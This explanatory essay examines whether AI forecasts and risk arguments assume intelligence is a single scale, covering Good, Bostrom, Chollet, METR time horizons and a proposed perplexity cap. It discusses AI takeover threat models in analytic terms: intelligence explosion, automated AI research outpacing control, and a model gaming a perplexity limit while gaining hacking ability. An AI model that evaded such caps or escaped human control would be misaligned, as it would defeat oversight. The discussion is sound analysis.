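Cotra's model uses the brain only to estimate how much computing human-level AI would require. Its other inputs are spending, computer prices and the efficiency of algorithms, which are facts about the AI industry that researchers can measure without any view on how people think.

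Carlsmith's estimate requires the weakest assumption, that a computer with the right software could do the brain's tasks. This doesn't require the brain to be a computer, but it also doesn't predict when such software will arrive, since fast enough computers already existed in 2020. Moravec and Kurzweil got a date by also assuming that the software would arrive at about the same time as the hardware. Moravec's reason was that AI programs tend to improve as quickly as researchers get faster machines. That claim about machines has held up much better than the predicted date of 2010.

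Cotra's training yardsticks depend most on the analogy, because they assume that training a network is enough like growing up, or evolving, to need a comparable amount of computing. Training runs have already passed the childhood yardstick without producing AGI, unless one now chooses a higher estimate for the brain. The evolutionary yardstick may still work as an upper limit, because engineers who understand something about the problem should need less computing than blind trial and error did. An upper limit gives a reason to think AGI is possible by some distant date, but it doesn't support choosing 2052 in particular.

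Even without the comparison to the brain, measured trends support the claim that models will become more capable as developers use more computing power and better algorithms. The trends do not show how much computing power is enough for AGI. Forecasters who want to predict a date need another threshold, such as models being able to complete tasks of a certain length.

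## Forecasts and warnings that place intelligence on a single scale

Many warnings about AI say that machines will pass human intelligence, improve themselves and become too powerful for people to control. This makes intelligence sound like a single quantity, such as height, in which machines can overtake people. Critics object that no such quantity exists. Some steps of the argument depend on it, but others work just as well without it.

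### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

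Thorstad lists later defenders of the idea, including the philosopher David Chalmers and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The best-known modern version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". As quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Bostrom also describes AI starting below the human baseline on any reasonable measure of general ability, then matching one person, later matching all of humanity combined, and finally far exceeding it.

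| Step in the argument | Where it treats intelligence as one quantity |
|---|---|
| Machines will reach human intelligence and pass it | People and machines need places on the same scale |
| A machine above the human level will be better than people at designing AI | A high place on the scale has to bring skill at this particular job |
| Each machine will design a better one, so intelligence will grow explosively | The scale needs units, because growth has no speed without them |
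| A machine far above people will gain power over them | Power has to increase with a machine's place on the scale |
| If the machine's goals conflict with ours, people may lose control of their future | Nowhere |

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on a weaker assumption than a single scale of intelligence. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers many intellectual activities without combining them into one measure, and the explosion requires only one of them, designing machines. Bostrom also names particular skills that would give a machine power, such as hacking, strategy and technological research.

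### Minds and their situations

François Chollet, who later proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, criticized the argument in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He said that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, surroundings, other people and a culture. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to use eight arms, and that a gifted child born 10,000 years ago, with no writing and few intellectual challenges, would have achieved far less than the same child could today. Chollet concluded that improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up one conveyor belt does not make a factory produce more.

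Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, yet humans still became far more capable than chimpanzees. He also argued that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot of it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned on its own in three days to play Go better than any human, without studying centuries of recorded human games.

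AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that the time people take to learn something does not limit how fast a machine can learn it. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play it against itself very quickly. A new drug has to be tried in patients, whose bodies take time to respond. Chollet's objection is therefore stronger for work like drug testing than for games like Go.

Chollet also argued that if brains determined what people could achieve, those with extremely high IQs would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains are close variants of one design. Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large or 10,000 times as fast as other people's, so his life is little evidence of what a brain that large or fast could do. This reply defeats Chollet's inference, but it does not show that a much larger or faster mind would gain power.

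The two come closest to a question that evidence could answer when they discuss bottlenecks. Chollet expected other parts of the research system to hold back any part that improved. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress might speed up only 50 times. A standard formula, Amdahl's law, shows what this guess implies:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

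Here s is the share of research time that nobody can speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, and k is how many times faster everything else becomes. With k at 1,000, a 50-fold speed-up implies that s is about 2%. If s were 10%, the speed-up would be just under 10. Researchers can estimate s by recording how they spend their time, without deciding whether intelligence is one thing.

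### Power and access

In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to inferring power from intelligence. They argue that power over the world comes from tools, accumulated knowledge and institutions, and is not a property of a mind. People today have much the same brains as people had several thousand years ago, yet they can change the planet's climate. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that both utopian and dystopian visions treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

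Their alternative divides the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Each stage takes time, and people can refuse or regulate a product before it has much effect.

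The comparison with our ancestors shows that a human brain alone is not enough to give people the power that modern humans have. But brains still matter, since chimpanzees that live near libraries and laboratories have gained nothing from them. A capable machine might also use the tools and institutions that people have already built.

Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect gradual change in law firms and hospitals, but some uses of AI hardly depend on diffusion. A program that can break into computer networks can do so without their owners adopting it. And a company that uses its own models for AI research doesn't have to wait for others to adopt them, so there may be little delay between a better model and faster research.

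### Strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant" systems for AI that is far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel build on this idea in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by the ability to achieve goals in various environments, but they see no correct way to decide how much each should count.

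Suppose a machine scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in vision, while a person scores 50 and 95. The machine wins by 80 to 59 if mathematics makes up 80% of the total, but the person wins by 86 to 50 if vision does. The choice of weights can change the winner unless one side is ahead in everything. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence comes close to requiring such a lead, so it makes sense without a single scale.

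The term "human-level" is harder to defend, because a machine could go from being worse than people at many tasks to being better at nearly all of them without ever having a humanlike mix of abilities. Schneider warns that people who expect AI to become like us before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI has a different design from ours. That may be true, but it does not follow from their account of intelligence. Machines could overtake people in many separate abilities, one after another, until people had no advantages left.

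For now, AI systems are uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% on the stricter measure, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

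Part of the drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time if its errors are independent. The researchers also chose their original questions partly because at least one of five earlier models had got them wrong, so the exam cannot show how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

Abilities vary even within vision. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, but every model tested failed on 61.8% of the counting questions. In *FlowBench* (2026), which covers spatial judgement, the same model beat people on questions about real scenes. For example, it was right 85.6% of the time about whether objects were within a certain distance, while people were right 71.3% of the time. On simulated scenes, people did better than all the standard models. These comparisons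 are rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions.

A model's failure to count mugs is therefore poor evidence about whether it can find a flaw in a bank's software, but better evidence about how far to trust it with work that depends on reading pictures.

### Restating the argument by task

Yudkowsky pointed out to Chollet that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses do not, and invited him to call the gap whatever he liked. The argument for an intelligence explosion can also be made without the word "intelligence", in terms of a job that AI might do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, writes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that AI agents may come to match human researchers on projects lasting months. In some economic models, automating AI research could then compress many years of progress into months.

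Stated this way, the argument is that AI systems will take over much of AI research, that progress will accelerate, and that the resulting systems will be able to do dangerous things before people know how to control them. A machine could do all of this even if it could not count mugs, so the argument does not depend on a common factor behind the machine's abilities.

It could still be wrong, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose a team of AI systems takes 12 months to produce an upgrade that doubles its working speed, and every later upgrade doubles it again.

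| Work needed for each upgrade | Months until each upgrade |
|---|---|
| Same as the one before | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … |
| Twice as much as the one before | 12, 12, 12, 12 … |
| Three times as much as the one before | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 … |

In the top row, the team could fit any number of upgrades into 24 months until it reached a physical limit. In the bottom row, progress slows even though the team keeps getting faster. Theories of general intelligence do not predict which row describes AI research, so people have to look at the research itself to find out.

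METR assessed the pace of AI progress at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR estimated that AI use caused around 80% of the acceleration, but considered this figure very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant rather than a replacement.

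This is the most direct evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. One doubling of the pace also does not show that the next one will come sooner.

METR's calculation of "twice as fast" used an index of benchmark scores, so it again measures progress on a single scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains why the units of such a scale are doubtful. An index can usually rank models correctly, but the sizes of the gaps between them depend on the curve its designers choose to relate ability to scores, and different curves may fit the data equally well. Benchmarks released since 2024 also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so progress on the index could appear to speed up partly because of the new tests. METR could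 avoid this difficulty by timing how long similar research projects take with and without AI.

### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

METR's best-known measure has a more familiar unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes skilled people. METR finds it by fitting a curve to a model's results, which one can write as:

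P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people t hours, h is the horizon, and α determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and α is 1, the model has an 89% chance of completing a one-hour task and an 11% chance of completing a 64-hour one.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that seems fairly reliable. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor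 of 2.3 in either direction.

A horizon in hours is still not a quantity of intelligence. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives horizons of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion to minutes, this one update would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. The update looks much smaller when progress is counted in doublings. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the horizon of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 30 seconds. That makes about nine doublings from GPT-3.5 to Opus 4.5, and little more than one from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The data do not determine which scale shows the true shape of progress in "capability", but they do support a forecast that models will soon complete longer tasks of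 the same kind.

The length of task that AI can complete depends greatly on the kind of task. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks involved no other people or AI agents, seldom required careful use of limited resources and rarely punished mistakes. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that the graph covers software development, not "most things" people can do in the same number of hours. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons than extrapolations from METR's graph.

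METR has begun to test work that requires more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new ways of evaluating AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter to the restated argument because AI research involves deciding what to try as well as writing code. If models remain poor at such decisions, people will have to keep making them, and the time this takes could limit how much research speeds up.

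### Capping AI by how well it predicts text

OpenAI's leaders have proposed using a single measure to regulate AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

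perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave the piece of text that actually came next. If it gave one piece a probability of 1/2 and another 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely pieces each time. A lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity has an exact definition, and using it requires someone to choose the text but not to decide how much mathematics should count relative to nursing. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

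Kaplan's objection is serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text. A company could stay within the limit while its model became much better at hacking. Human reaction time has a similar weakness as a measure of intelligence. It can be measured exactly and correlates weakly with scores on mental tests, but someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as clever. A perplexity limit might still be a useful early warning if combined with direct tests of dangerous abilities.

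### Eighteen months of forecasts

The recent record gives little support to people who conclude from the confusion about general intelligence that AI will progress slowly. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, were furthest off. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

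Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September. METR's study of Anthropic surprised specialists too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

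Revenue and mathematics scores can rise quickly whether or not general intelligence exists. Even if AGI was a confused idea, that was no reason in early 2025 to expect slow growth in either. Predicting a slowdown requires evidence about its possible causes, such as a shortage of computing power or training data, or research problems that are getting harder.

The record does not confirm the idea of general intelligence either, since the forecasts Todd scored did not test it. Eighteen months is also short enough that a single cause, such as unexpectedly good training methods, could explain many of the errors. Forecasters who adjust for having been too cautious could overshoot next time.

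### A machine's IQ

Some claims hold only if intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and claims about a machine's IQ are the clearest example. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. But a person's IQ is a guide to their other abilities only because of correlations that psychologists have found among people, so a model's IQ does not show whether it could run an office.

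Claims that a future machine will be a thousand times as intelligent as a person fail because IQ has no true zero. A person with an IQ of 150 is therefore not 50% more intelligent than one with an IQ of 100. Capability indexes for AI have the same limitation. Epoch AI originally scored GPT-5 at 2.7 on its index and now scores it at 150, because it changed the index's scale.

We should also give up the reassuring idea that AI must spend time at a recognisably human level before it becomes dangerous. Nor can sceptics infer from a model's failure at an easy task that it ranks below us and is therefore harmless.

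Forecasters can predict that machines will outperform people at nearly every task, or will automate AI research, without assuming that intelligence lies on a single scale. They can also claim that "AI will surpass human intelligence and so become dangerous" without that assumption, if "intelligence" is short for a list of abilities. They then have to say which abilities would create the danger and how a machine with those abilities could escape human control.
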